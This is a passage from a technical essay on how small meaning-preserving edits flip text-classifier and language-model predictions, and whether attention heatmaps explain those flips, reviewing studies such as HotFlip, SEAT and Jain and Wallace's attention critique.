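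For a sentiment classifier that reads whole words, Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed a swap only if the two words had the same part of speech and their vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They also ruled out swapping a word for another form of itself and replacing common function words. Under these rules, they found only 41 sentences whose label flipped after one or two swaps, or 2% of those the classifier had labelled correctly. One was a negative review that called "enigma" a good name for an obtuse film. Replacing "good" with "terrific" flipped the label.

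HotFlip searches for harmful swaps, so a synonym that someone picks without looking at the classifier would presumably cause a flip less often than HotFlip's 2%. That figure doesn't apply to symbols, because the rule about function words excludes changing "and" to "&", and a symbol's vector may be far from the vector of the word it stands for.

Misspellings were much more effective against a second classifier, which read news stories character by character. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about Soweto moved the prediction from world news, at 57% confidence, to science and technology, at 95%. People who sorted such stories into topics were 87.49% accurate on clean texts and 85.71% on the edited ones, so the misspellings rarely hid the meaning. The Soweto example also shows that a one-letter edit can move a prediction well past the threshold, from low confidence in one topic to high confidence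 in another.

Software can help people find such weak points. In a project at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) built a tool for attacking a classifier that was supposed to detect injuries in stories. Clicking on a token brought up replacements, sorted by how much each would lower the injury score. In an informal test, one contractor produced a successful attack every 20 minutes with the tool and one in 3.5 hours without it. The contractors tended to drift towards borderline cases, where it was debatable whether anyone had been hurt.

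A valid edit can still look odd. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, asked crowdworkers to rate film reviews from 1 (very confident that a person wrote it without computer alteration) to 5 (very confident that a computer altered it). Unedited reviews averaged 2.05 and edited ones 2.42. Misspellings (2.55) and BAE's replacements (2.68) were the most suspicious, while TextFooler's reviews averaged 2.24. Readers who see only the edited version will therefore often have no reason to look twice at the changed word unless the heatmap highlights it.

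### What a symbol swap does to the input

Changing "20% off" to "20 percent off" leaves the offer the same for a human reader, but it changes which tokens a model receives, sometimes how many, and how often they appeared in its training data. Tran (2026), in *perturber*, describes an IBM Research tool with a catalogue of 68 edits, most of which preserve meaning, and gives a reason why each might affect a language model. The edits include writing out units after numbers, expanding "e.g." to "for example", adding a comma to 1000, and replacing emoji with text emoticons. For several of these, Tran's reason is that the two forms mean the same thing but split into different tokens and occur at different rates in training text.

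Aluguvelly (2026), in *When Informal Text Breaks NLI*, tested how emoji affect natural language inference, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. An average of 3.2 words per example were replaced with related emoji. On a dataset based on image captions, accuracy fell by 8.1 percentage points for ELECTRA, a small transformer, and by 8.0 for a large RoBERTa model. GPT-4o-mini, a general language model that had no training on the task, lost 4.9 points.

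The two trained classifiers lost the same amount for different reasons. ELECTRA's tokenizer has a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and replaces anything it can't represent with a single placeholder. At least one placeholder appeared in 93.6% of the emoji examples. RoBERTa's tokenizer can build any character out of bytes, so it never needs a placeholder, but it splits emoji into several pieces. Its average number of tokens per word rose from 1.15 to 1.35.

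In one example, an emoji stands for the person selling donuts in both sentences. ELECTRA received "a", a placeholder for the emoji and "selling donuts" for both sentences, and no longer predicted that the second followed from the first. Its answer is understandable, because the placeholders could have stood for two different people.

If the software draws attention weights over the original text, the heatmap will shade an emoji even when the model received only a placeholder for unknown tokens. Swapping that emoji for another unknown one would leave the prediction and every weight unchanged, and a reader might wrongly conclude that the model has learned to treat the two emoji as equivalent. Heatmaps should therefore show the tokens that the model received.

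The results of two remedies support Aluguvelly's account. Converting the emoji back to words before tokenization raised ELECTRA's accuracy from 80.93% to 88.71%, close to the 89.07% it scored on the original text. Training ELECTRA on examples with emoji raised it only to 84.67%, presumably because training cannot recover information that the tokenizer discards. For RoBERTa, which still receives the pieces of each emoji, the two remedies worked about equally well (92.70% and 92.74%).

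How often a token appears in training can matter even when the tokenizer can represent it. Aluguvelly also added slang such as "no cap" or "deadass" to the end of the second sentence. These expressions add emphasis but no information. Both tokenizers can represent them, but they never appear in the training data for this task. ELECTRA lost 9.0 points and RoBERTa lost 3.4. When "deadass" followed "boys play football", ELECTRA classified the sentence as contradicting a description of two boys playing football. Replacing ordinary phrases with slang, such as "going to" with "gonna", lowered performance by at most 1.1 points.

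A spam filter might similarly have learned to treat "£" and "pounds" differently if most training messages with "£" were spam and most with "pounds" came from friends splitting a bill. Flipping the label on the prize message would still be a mistake, but the polarity score for "£" would reflect a real pattern in the training data.

Capital letters can have the same effect as symbols. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts how urgent a patient's message is. On 200 inputs, the prediction changed for 31.5% when the text was in capitals, 21.0% after one realistic typo, 5.0% without punctuation, and none with extra spaces. These rates are weak evidence about other classifiers, because the inputs came from only nine distinct sentences and the model was close to its decision threshold throughout. The classifier's tokenizer distinguishes capitals from lowercase letters, so *KinyaMed*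 describes the capitalized text as a different input rather than the change in prediction as a fragile response to the same input.

Developers could prevent many of these flips by first converting all symbols, capitals or emoji to a standard form. "£900" and "900 pound" would then be the same input and get the same label and heatmap. *KinyaMed* advises against this for its own classifier, arguing that it would hide the fragility and discard information that the tokenizer can use. The objection seems reasonable when capitals might carry meaning, but it is weaker for an emoji that the tokenizer would delete anyway.

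### Do current language models still flip?

Many people now use general language models as classifiers by asking for a label or comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. Older models could be extremely sensitive to format. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) cites work from 2023 and 2024 in which subtle changes to the text changed accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. In recent tests, changes to spelling and punctuation had much smaller average effects, though individual answers still flipped.

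Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, tested six models from the Qwen3 and Gemma-3 families on French tasks that included rating reviews and natural language inference. They removed apostrophes, removed accents or added typos, at two intensities. The higher intensity altered about 5% of words for apostrophes and 10% for the other edits, and it lowered accuracy by 0.63 to 1.79 points. Typos lowered accuracy the most, by up to 4.02 points. In one case, Qwen3-14B correctly answered a question about dividing 30,000 by 10 twice, even with some accents missing, but answered incorrectly when one more accent was removed.

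The larger models in each family lost less accuracy. All six models date from 2025 and have at most 32 billion parameters, so the strongest models of late 2026 may well do better on these edits.

Yu and colleagues sorted the originally correct answers by the gap in probability between the model's top two choices. For every model, flips were most common in the quarter with the smallest gaps. Many of these flips probably resemble the one in Classifier B, which was close to its threshold.

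The edits can also make a probability printed beside a heatmap less trustworthy. When Qwen3-14B gave its answer a probability of about 46%, it was right 51% of the time on original texts but only 34% on heavily edited ones.

Average accuracy also understates how many labels change, because an edit can turn some wrong answers into right ones. Tran tested several models on 1,172 multiple-choice science questions, using edits such as typing "off" for "of". This kind of confusion lowered accuracy by an average of only 0.85 points but changed around fifty answers per model, or about 4%. For instance, if 30 answers became wrong and 20 became right, accuracy would fall by 0.85 points. When "off" replaced "of" in a question about which option is not a form of precipitation, one model changed its answer from wind to snow. Doubling the spaces in another question, about which object is opaque, changed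 a model's answer from a brick wall to stained glass.

*Brittlebench* (2026), a test suite by Romanou and colleagues, applied meaning-preserving edits to standard benchmarks and found that the edits changed performance across tasks, model sizes and reasoning settings, including in commercial models. According to Tran's summary, accuracy dropped by up to 12%, and a single kind of edit reversed the ranking of two models in 63% of cases.

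Some apparent flips have nothing to do with the edit. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) examined language models that label content as safe or unsafe according to a written rubric. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning flipped 3.5% to 7.6% of verdicts in three of the four models, after subtracting the rate at which verdicts flipped on a rerun with no changes. The fourth, GPT-5.4-mini, flipped 7% to 9% of its verdicts before that subtraction, but it also flipped 6.8% on the unchanged rerun. The remaining difference of 1.1% could easily be chance.

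Classifiers that use no random sampling can have a similar problem. *Same Text, Different Prediction* (2026) kept the trained model and the text fixed, changed one setting of the software that runs the model, and found that predictions could still change. For example, software often pads short texts so that all texts in a batch have the same length, and in some implementations the padding shifts the position numbers of the real tokens. Before attributing a flip to "pounds", one should run the original message several times, and run both messages alone under identical settings.

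### Lining up two heatmaps

When an edit changes the number of tokens, the two heatmaps are not directly comparable, because added tokens take weight from the others. With equal weights, each token gets 0.10 in a ten-token message but 0.083 in a twelve-token one. Every unchanged word then looks slightly fainter, although the unchanged words still have the same weight as each other. *Harnessing the linguistic signal to predict scalar inferences* (2019) attributes part of a pattern in its attention weights to this length effect and repeats one comparison with rescaled weights.

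Moving tokens closer together can also change the attention weights by itself. In an example from *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022), the attention from "metric" to "amazing" was 0.07. Deleting the word "is" made the two words neighbours and raised the weight to 0.12. Replacing "is" with the unknown-token placeholder, which kept the positions the same, raised it only to 0.08.

*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) notes that matching the items of two explanations is simple if they have the same length and the edits only substitute single words. "%" and "percent" can meet that condition, but an emoji and its name often can't. Suppose someone replaces a thumbs-up emoji with the words "thumbs up" in this invented message:

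| Part of the message | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|
| great | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| offer | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| emoji, or "thumbs up" | 0.20 | 0.14 + 0.14 = 0.28 |

Adding the weights of "thumbs" and "up" shows that the edited part gained attention. Comparing single tokens suggests instead that everything lost attention, since the emoji had 0.20 and neither word has more than 0.14. A sum is the natural choice because attention itself adds up weighted vectors. Rescaling the weights of the unchanged words to add up to 1 gives "great" 0.625 and "offer" 0.375 in both versions, so the edit took weight from them in equal proportion.

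For the prize message, the same approach treats "£" and "pound" as one part and "900" as another, wherever they appear in the sentence. Comparing tokens by position would match "£" with "900" and report a change even if every token had kept its weight.

No published study appears to have measured attention weights before and after people replaced symbols with words. The nearest evidence is in *E-Bench* (2024), where one word's attention to "regular expression" almost vanished when the text said "regex" instead. The model, Llama 2, was writing responses rather than classifying texts, and *E-Bench* chose its examples from cases where the response had become much worse.

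## What attention does when a small edit flips the prediction

*On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models* (2019) gives the clearest published picture of attention before and after a flip. Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues attacked two classifiers that sort Yelp reviews into positive and negative, BERT and a bidirectional LSTM with pooling attention. An algorithm searched for a single-word replacement that would flip the label. For the review "I truly enjoyed my visit here", replacing "enjoyed" with "jammed" flipped BERT's prediction from positive to negative, and replacing "my" with "cello" did the same to the LSTM's.

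Their figure gives one attention weight per word. Matching the words and weights in order gives this table:

| Word | BERT before | BERT after | LSTM before | LSTM after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.066 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.058 |
| truly | 0.228 | 0.238 | 0.093 | 0.064 |
| enjoyed | 0.126 | 0.133 (jammed) | 0.528 | 0.309 |
| my | 0.067 | 0.067 | 0.130 | 0.059 (cello) |
| visit | 0.118 | 0.118 | 0.090 | 0.267 |
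| here | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.055 | 0.125 |

In BERT, no attention weight changed by more than 0.01. "Truly" is the brightest word in both heatmaps, and "jammed" is slightly brighter than "enjoyed" was. Someone comparing the shades could not tell that the label had reversed.

The LSTM's attention moved much more. The weight of "enjoyed" fell by 0.219, though the edit didn't touch that word, and the weight of "visit" almost tripled. The weight of the edited word fell from 0.130 for "my" to 0.059 for "cello", which is the second-faintest word. "Enjoyed" is still the brightest, so a reader who takes the brightest word as the reason would conclude that "enjoyed" made the LSTM label the review negative.

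The printed weights add up to less than 1, presumably because the figure omits punctuation and BERT's special tokens. If we count the missing weight as one extra token, the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between the two heatmaps is about 0.0002 for BERT and 0.06 for the LSTM. The LSTM's JSD is roughly 300 times larger, but still less than a tenth of the maximum of 0.69.

Neither edit is trivial. "I truly jammed my visit here" barely makes sense, and it lacks the one word that made the review positive. When Hsieh and colleagues showed edited reviews to crowdworkers, 68.8% of responses matched the original label for edits that attacked BERT, and 52.1% for edits that attacked the LSTM. Random guessing would match half the time, so many of these edits must have changed the meaning or left readers unsure of it. The LSTM's flip on "cello" is clearly an error, though, because the customer in that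 odd sentence still enjoyed something.

### Why BERT's first layer barely moves

For attacks that used attention, Hsieh and colleagues averaged the weights from BERT's first layer over its 12 heads. The figure presumably shows the same weights. If so, their stability is not very surprising, because an edit has had little chance to spread to other tokens by the first layer.

Each vector that enters the first layer depends only on one token and its position. Replacing a single token with another single token therefore changes one vector, x_j. For any other token i, the only attention score that changes is the one for position j:

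s'_ij − s_ij = x_i · (W_Q W_Kᵀ Δx),

where Δx is the change in x_j, and W_Q and W_K are the matrices that produce queries and keys. Softmax then multiplies all the other weights in that row by the same factor. Within one head, the ratio between the weights that "here" gives to "truly" and "visit" can't change at all.

Hsieh and colleagues also proved that the affected score usually changes little. If the token vectors are spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions and Δx has length at most δ, the expected change is at most ‖W_Q‖ ‖W_K‖ δ / √d. For BERT's 768-dimensional vectors, √d is about 28. Real token vectors aren't spread so evenly, and δ may not be small when a whole word is replaced, so the theorem makes it plausible, but not certain, that the first layer is stable.

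A bidirectional LSTM lacks this protection because a new word can alter the vectors at all other positions. Under the same attack, the vectors changed by an average of 83% of their original length in the LSTM and 56% in BERT.

Hsieh and colleagues plotted how an edit changes BERT's vectors layer by layer. They found that the changes affect few tokens after the first layer but spread to the whole sentence in later ones. The classifier uses the final-layer vectors, so a heatmap of the first layer misses most of the edit's effect.

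### Attacking the brightest word

If the brightest word in the heatmap were the reason for the decision, replacing it should be a good way to flip the label. Hsieh and colleagues tested this on 100 reviews that all their models had classified correctly. They chose one word in each review and looked for replacements that kept the vector for the whole sentence close to the original. One attack targeted the word with the highest attention weight, and another the word with the lowest. A third swapped each word in turn for a blank vector and targeted the word whose removal changed the output most, which is nearly a leave-one-out score. They repeated the comparison on natural language inference.

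| How the attack chose the word | LSTM, reviews | BERT, reviews | LSTM, inference | BERT, inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest effect | 78% | 50% | 95% | 75% |
| Highest attention | 62% | 17% | 78% | 51% |
| Lowest attention | 16% | 10% | 55% | 52% |

The percentages are the shares of texts whose label flipped. Attention was a decent guide to where the LSTM was vulnerable, but a poor one for BERT. In at least 33 of the 100 reviews, replacing the word with the most attention did not flip BERT's label, but replacing another word could. On the inference task, replacing the word with the least attention flipped the label as often as replacing the word with the most.

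Fewer than 10% of the attacks succeeded when Hsieh and colleagues instead chose the word with the most attention in BERT's last layer, even though the classifier reads that layer's output.

An attack can fail on a word that matters because no replacement flips the prediction. If the word with the most attention is "the", for example, perhaps no substitute would make the classifier call a positive review negative. But the attack that chooses words by their effect on the prediction has the same limitation, and it did three times as well on the reviews BERT classified.

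Later work supports parts of this. *iFlip* (2026) presents a method that edits a text in several rounds to flip its label, and can use feedback about which words an attribution method scores as important. The paper reports that this feedback produced fewer flips than other kinds, and suggests that changing only the important words often isn't enough to reverse an inference label. The ranking of models also held up for small edits in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025). Most successful attacks replaced just one word, and among those that replaced one to three, the bidirectional LSTM was more vulnerable than BERT, and BERT more than RoBERTa.

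### Two synonyms and a flipped film review

"Jammed" and "cello" are strange replacements. *SEAT* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives a much better example of a trivial edit, changing "This film is just plain horrible" to "This movie is just plain terrible". The edit moved an ordinary BERT classifier with attention from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive.

The JSD between the two heatmaps was 0.012, less than 2% of the maximum, though Hu and colleagues say that the heatmap changed significantly. For a text of two equally weighted tokens, a JSD of 0.012 would mean the weights going from 0.50 and 0.50 to about 0.65 and 0.35. That change is visible if one looks for it, but modest compared with the change in the prediction, which went from near certainty to the opposite label.

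Their averages over whole datasets are far larger. They replaced one random word in each text with its closest synonym, which they found by comparing word vectors. The last column below relies on the JSD being at most 0.69 times the share of attention weight that moves from one token to another.

| Dataset | Average JSD | Share of weight that must have moved |
|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.315 | at least 45% |
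| Hate | 0.491 | at least 71% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 0.585 | at least 84% |
| Emotion | 0.628 | at least 91% |

These numbers are surprising for a single synonym, especially since two synonyms moved so little weight in the example. Some of the replacements may not have been true synonyms, because words with different meanings can have similar vectors, as "good" and "bad" often do. The reported results also show signs of errors.

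Most of the total variation distances (TVDs) that Hu and colleagues print in the figure don't match the predicted probabilities. A change from 99.9% negative to 59.2% positive is a TVD of 0.591, but they print 0.230. For two other training methods, they print 0.080 where the probabilities give 0, and 0.260 where they give 0.567. Only the value for their own method roughly fits, at 0.012 instead of 0.010. In their tables, the TVDs for ordinary attention go as high as 28, though by their own definition a TVD can't exceed 1. They can't be percentages either, because another example goes from 99.9% negative to 99.9% positive and has a printed TVD of only 2.321. It seems best to ignore all of the printed TVDs.

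The second sign is in the table of synonym results. Every row except the one for ordinary attention repeats the JSDs from an appendix table for a different experiment, in which Hu and colleagues added random noise to word vectors. Two experiments would not produce results identical to three digits, so someone probably copied the wrong rows. The values for ordinary attention are not duplicated and may be right, but someone should repeat the measurement before anyone relies on them.

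### Why the two pictures of BERT differ

Even if the averages are too high, Hu and colleagues and Hsieh and colleagues could both be right about BERT, because they looked at different weights. Hu and colleagues put a separate pooling attention layer on top of BERT and plotted its weights. This layer's input vectors have already passed through BERT, so one new word can change all of them and therefore every attention score. The weights in Hsieh and colleagues' attacks come from the input end of the model, before the edit has spread.

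In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) measured how much word replacements could change the attention in each of BERT's 144 heads. Attention in later layers tended to be easier to change than in earlier ones, while heads within the same layer were about equally stable. The researchers kept the heads separate because they expected the effects to average out otherwise, which is another reason why an average over 12 heads appears stable.

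With the same model and the same edit, one developer's heatmap could hardly change while another's changes a lot, depending on which layer each developer plots and how they combine the heads. A report that "attention stayed stable" means little unless it specifies both.

### Training attention to be stable

SEAT stands for "stable and explainable attention". Hu and colleagues consider instability an obstacle to faithfulness, and their remedy is to replace the ordinary attention weights w with new weights w̃ that meet three conditions:

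1. The predictions with w̃ are close to the predictions with w.
2. The tokens with the largest weights are mostly the same. In the experiments, this applies to the top seven.
3. Adding any noise δ of size at most R to w̃ changes the prediction by at most α.

Training combines the conditions by minimising the sum of the difference in predictions, a penalty for differences in the top weights, and the largest change in the prediction that the noise can cause. At each step, an inner loop searches for the most harmful noise, and an outer loop adjusts w̃ to reduce its effect.

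On the film example, SEAT kept the prediction at 98.9% negative after the edit, and the two heatmaps were practically identical, with a JSD of 0.000000084. This is good behaviour when a word is swapped for a synonym, since neither the prediction nor the reasons for it should change.

The problem is the third condition, which limits how much the prediction changes when the *weights* change, but not how much the weights change when the text does. In the notation of pooling attention, noise changes the score S by Σ δ_t s_t, where s_t is a token's polarity score. The prediction stays nearly the same under any noise only if the polarity scores are small or S is so extreme that the output function barely responds. Hu and colleagues describe the ideal as an unlimited R and an α of zero. A model that reached this ideal would make the same prediction with any attention weights, so its heatmap would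 explain nothing. Their trained models fall well short of this ideal, but the more stable a model is in this sense, the less its attention weights influence the prediction.

Kitada and Iyatomi (2021), in *Attention Meets Perturbations*, had used a similar idea, called adversarial training for attention. At each training step, they calculated the gradient g of the loss with respect to the attention scores, before softmax. They then added the change that would do roughly the most damage for its size,

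r = ε g / ‖g‖,

where ε sets the size, and trained the model to classify the text correctly both with and without r. A variant builds r from the differences between the scores of the words in a sentence, which sharpens the contrast between them.

On SST, the correlation between attention weights and gradient scores rose from 0.652 to 0.852 with the basic method and to 0.876 with the variant. Replacing r with random noise lowered it to 0.531. Yet all three kinds of training raised the classifier's F1 score from 79.3% to around 82%. Training can therefore make a model more robust to disturbed attention while reducing the agreement between its attention and its gradients.

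The higher correlation is a point in favour of adversarial training, because gradients measure how strongly the output responds to each word. But Kitada and Iyatomi didn't measure how their heatmaps respond to edited texts, and they used only recurrent networks. When Hu and colleagues added slight noise to word vectors in a recurrent network, attention after adversarial training shifted more than ordinary attention on all four datasets. On SST, the JSD was 0.047 after adversarial training, compared with 0.019 for ordinary attention. This makes sense, since the training makes a model's output less sensitive to odd attention weights but isn't designed to keep the weights steady.

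### Does stability bring faithfulness?

Hu and colleagues conclude that more stable attention gives a more faithful explanation. Their best evidence is a test that removed the tokens with the most attention from each text and measured how far the model's confidence in its prediction fell, a score called comprehensiveness. A larger fall suggests that the heatmap highlighted tokens that mattered to the prediction. SEAT scored higher than ordinary attention for all 12 combinations of three networks and four datasets, though the scale is unclear because some scores exceed 6 and a difference between two probabilities can't exceed 1.

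However, SEAT differs from ordinary attention in more than its stability. Hu and colleagues also trained versions with only some of the conditions, and these are more informative. Here are the comprehensiveness scores on SST:

| Added to ordinary attention | RNN | Bidirectional LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.744 | 5.182 | 0.003 |
| Stability condition only | 5.280 | 2.219 | 0.002 |
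| Top-token condition only | 5.944 | 5.167 | 0.210 |
| Both (SEAT) | 6.016 | 5.435 | 0.497 |

The stability condition alone lowered the score in all three networks, but most of BERT's improvement required the condition that keeps the top tokens close to those of ordinary attention. A second test, in which the model received only the brightest tokens, gives stability stronger support. In all three networks, the stability condition alone brought the model's confidence closer to its confidence on the full text. Together, the results support SEAT as a whole better than they support the claim that stability is what makes it faithful.

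A heatmap that never changes also can't show that the decision changed. Suppose someone replaces "horrible" with "wonderful" and the label correctly becomes positive. If the weights stay the same to seven decimal places, comparing the heatmaps reveals nothing about the change, as with Classifiers A and B. Hu and colleagues test edits that shouldn't change the label, so their results don't show how SEAT's weights behave when the correct label changes.

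### When the heatmap changes and the label holds

An edit can also change the heatmap without changing the label. Ivankay and colleagues wrote an attack that looks for such edits. It first blanks out words one at a time to find which affect the explanation most. Starting with those, it tries up to 15 synonyms per word with the same part of speech, discards any that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that changes the explanation most.

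The experiments covered attention and two gradient methods. The attention weights came from an LSTM with an attention layer and from three transformers, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. The attack greatly reduced the correlation between the original and new explanations for every model and method, though attention seemed more stable in the transformers than in the LSTM.

Replacing words with random synonyms also changed the explanations substantially. Ivankay and colleagues replaced up to 40% of the words and summarized the correlation between the original and new explanations as an area, which would be 0.4 if the explanation never changed. In two of their comparisons, one of which used the LSTM's attention on news stories, the area was 0.14 to 0.17 for random synonyms and 0.01 or less for the full attack. These areas correspond to average correlations of around 0.4 and close to zero, respectively.

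A later attack by the same group makes less conspicuous edits. In *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022) used a language model to suggest words that fit the context. In one example, "press the delete key" became "hit the delete key". The classifier still labelled the text negative, with 95% confidence instead of 99%, but the correlation between the explanations before and after the edit was −0.05. The explanations in that example include negative values, so they can't be attention weights. Attention was again one of the three explanation methods tested, and the new attack changed explanations more than the old one for almost all combinations of method and model.

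Both papers treat such changes as a failure of faithfulness, but Ju and colleagues' objection that the model may have processed the two texts differently applies here too. It is particularly strong for attention because the model uses the attention weights in its computation. If they change, that part of the computation has changed, even if the label hasn't. A gradient method estimates something about the model from outside, so its estimate could be unstable even when the computation is stable. The heatmap still can't show whether the change in attention affected the output or was cancelled by other changes.

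### Retraining the same model

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can also change its heatmaps, even if the text stays the same. The seed is a number that determines the random choices made in training, such as the network's starting parameters and the order of the training texts. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, trained the same attention classifiers with ten different seeds and compared the heatmaps for each text. On average, 40% to 60% of the most important tokens differed between seeds.

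The classifiers were about equally accurate. On SST, for instance, the convolutional network (a model that reads short runs of words) averaged 82.0% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Gradient scores and explanations from LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of a text, varied in a similar way as attention did. Much of the variation therefore seems to come from the models and not from attention in particular. Averaging each model's parameters over the course of training made all three kinds of explanation more consistent.

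A different seed can't be the reason a heatmap changes when someone types "pounds" for "£", because the trained model is the same for both messages. But seeds limit what one can conclude from a single model. In the film example, Hu and colleagues also retrained the ordinary classifier with a new seed, without changing the text. The JSD was 0.008, compared with 0.012 for the two synonyms that flipped the label, while the prediction fell only from 99.9% to 97.9% negative. Retraining thus moved the heatmap two-thirds as far as the edit did but hardly affected the prediction. To claim that a type of classifier shifts its attention after a trivial edit, one should train several copies and check that most of them do. Defenders of attention have also used seeds as a baseline in their reply to critics.

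### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer work on small edits mostly concerns models that generate text. *FlashRT* (2026) found that after a change of about one token in Llama-3.1-8B's input, 96.2% of the tokens in the top fifth by attention weight stayed there. This suggests that small edits leave the general ranking mostly intact in a larger model too. But the few heads that matter for an answer could change a lot without much effect on this average, which also doesn't separate edits that changed the output from edits that didn't.

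*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) handles changes in length by dividing the input and output into segments and adding up the attention between them. It then measures how much each part of the output draws on different parts of the input after an edit. The paper presents this measure as a useful signal but cautions that attention is not a complete causal explanation, because shifts in attention are only one source of changed meaning.

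*Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) tested whether attention in text classifiers can locate the words that an attack algorithm changed. It measured how many of the changed words appeared among each method's 20 highest-ranked words. Gradient rankings included more than 80% of them when the attack had changed one to six words. Attention rankings got sharply worse beyond six words and included less than 40% in the most heavily edited texts, a decline similar to that of random guessing. Changing more than six words is well beyond a trivial edit, so this result is mainly evidence against using attention to detect heavy attacks.

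*How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to separating where attention moves from where it matters. The researchers altered encyclopedia text in six ways and recorded how evenly each of GPT-2's 144 heads spread its attention before and after. GPT-2 is an old model, and this version is no bigger than BERT. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, attention tended to spread out most in induction heads, which look for an earlier copy of the current phrase and attend to what came next. This spreading had a correlation of 0.571 with a head's induction score, but only 0.134 with its copying score, which measures how strongly the head promotes the tokens it attends to.

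Chan and colleagues then ran the model on the damaged text and restored one head's output at a time to what it had been on the clean text. The copying score best predicted how much the model recovered, with a correlation of 0.736. So the heads whose attention was most disturbed were generally not the heads whose repair helped most. They warn that these correlations don't establish a causal role for either type of head. They also couldn't run the repair test on synonyms, because synonyms can change the number of tokens. With synonyms, the spreading of attention was about equally related to both scores (0.329 and 0.331), so the sharp contrast between the scores may be specific to random replacements.

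## The dispute over attention as explanation

Hsieh et al. and Hu et al. changed the words of a text and recorded the effect on the attention weights. The best-known dispute about attention began in 2019 with the opposite experiment, in which Jain and Wallace kept each text the same, changed the weights, and recorded the effect on the prediction. Most of the replies took the same approach. Replacing "£" with "pounds" changes the text, and the model then computes new weights, so neither side's results are enough to settle whether a heatmap explains the flip.

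Jain and Wallace expected faithful attention weights to have two properties:

1. The weights should correlate with other measures of how much each token matters, such as gradient scores.
2. Different weights should lead to different predictions. If they don't, a heatmap of the other weights is an equally plausible explanation of the same prediction.

They tested both on text classification, question answering and natural language inference, and found neither consistently.

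### Agreement with gradients and leave-one-out scores

To compare attention with other measures, Jain and Wallace used Kendall's τ, which measures how similar two rankings of the same tokens are. It is the share of token pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give about 0. These are the averages for their classifiers, with a range where the two labels differ:

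| Dataset | Attention and gradients, LSTM | Attention and gradients, simple encoder | Attention and leave-one-out, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| SST (film review sentences) | 0.38–0.40 | 0.69 | 0.33–0.34 |
| 20 Newsgroups (baseball or hockey) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| AG News (world or business) | 0.35–0.42 | 0.75–0.77 | 0.32–0.35 |
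| Diabetes (hospital records) | 0.38–0.47 | 0.68 | 0.38–0.44 |

On IMDB, a τ of 0.30 means that the brighter of two words in a heatmap has the higher leave-one-out score about 65% of the time. This is better than guessing, but weak support for singling out one word in an average review of 179 words.

Attention agrees with gradients much better in the simple encoder, which handles each token separately, than in the LSTM. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM does worse because it mixes information between positions.

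A defender of attention could reply that gradients and leave-one-out scores aren't ground truth either, as Jain and Wallace concede. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in the survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which explanations of the same prediction had a median rank correlation below 0.5. But in the LSTMs, gradients and leave-one-out scores generally agreed with each other more than attention agreed with either, by over 0.2 on average. If irrelevant words were just adding noise to the rankings, the noise should also have lowered the agreement between gradients and leave-one-out scores.

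A more serious problem is that τ counts every pair of tokens equally. The hospital records in the diabetes task average 1,858 tokens, so three decisive words would appear in only about 0.3% of the pairs. A heatmap could highlight those three words and still have a low τ. Jain and Wallace acknowledge that attention might agree well with the other measures on only the top few tokens.

When an edit flips the decision, comparing attention weights with leave-one-out scores is still the more useful of their two tests, because it checks a token's weight against the effect of removing that token. It also distinguishes the two invented spam filters, which have identical heatmaps. The τ between weights and leave-one-out scores is −0.67 for Classifier A, where the heatmap is misleading, and 1 for Classifier B, where it isn't.

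### Different weights, same prediction

To test whether changing the attention weights changes the prediction, Jain and Wallace ran each text through the encoder once, kept the resulting vectors, and shuffled the weights among them 100 times. For many texts, the median change in the prediction was small even when one token had a large share of the attention. The median change was 0.006 for the film review in which "waste" stands out.

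They then searched for weights α̃ that differed as much as possible from the original weights α but hardly changed the prediction ŷ:

maximise JSD(α̃, α), subject to TVD(ŷ(α̃), ŷ(α)) ≤ 0.01.

For many texts, the search came close to the maximum JSD of 0.69. In the film review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the score stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that "waste" and "was" can't both be responsible for the score, so highlighting the words with the most attention is a misleading way to explain the prediction.

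Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), who wrote the main reply, *Attention is not not Explanation*, find this result unsurprising. A classifier with two labels reduces the whole text to one number, and an average IMDB review has 179 weights that can combine in many ways to produce it. Even a message of four tokens leaves plenty of room:

| Token | Original weight in A and B | Other weights for A | Other weights for B |
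|---|---|---|---|
| win | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| £ | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.63 |
| 500 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| now | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.37 |

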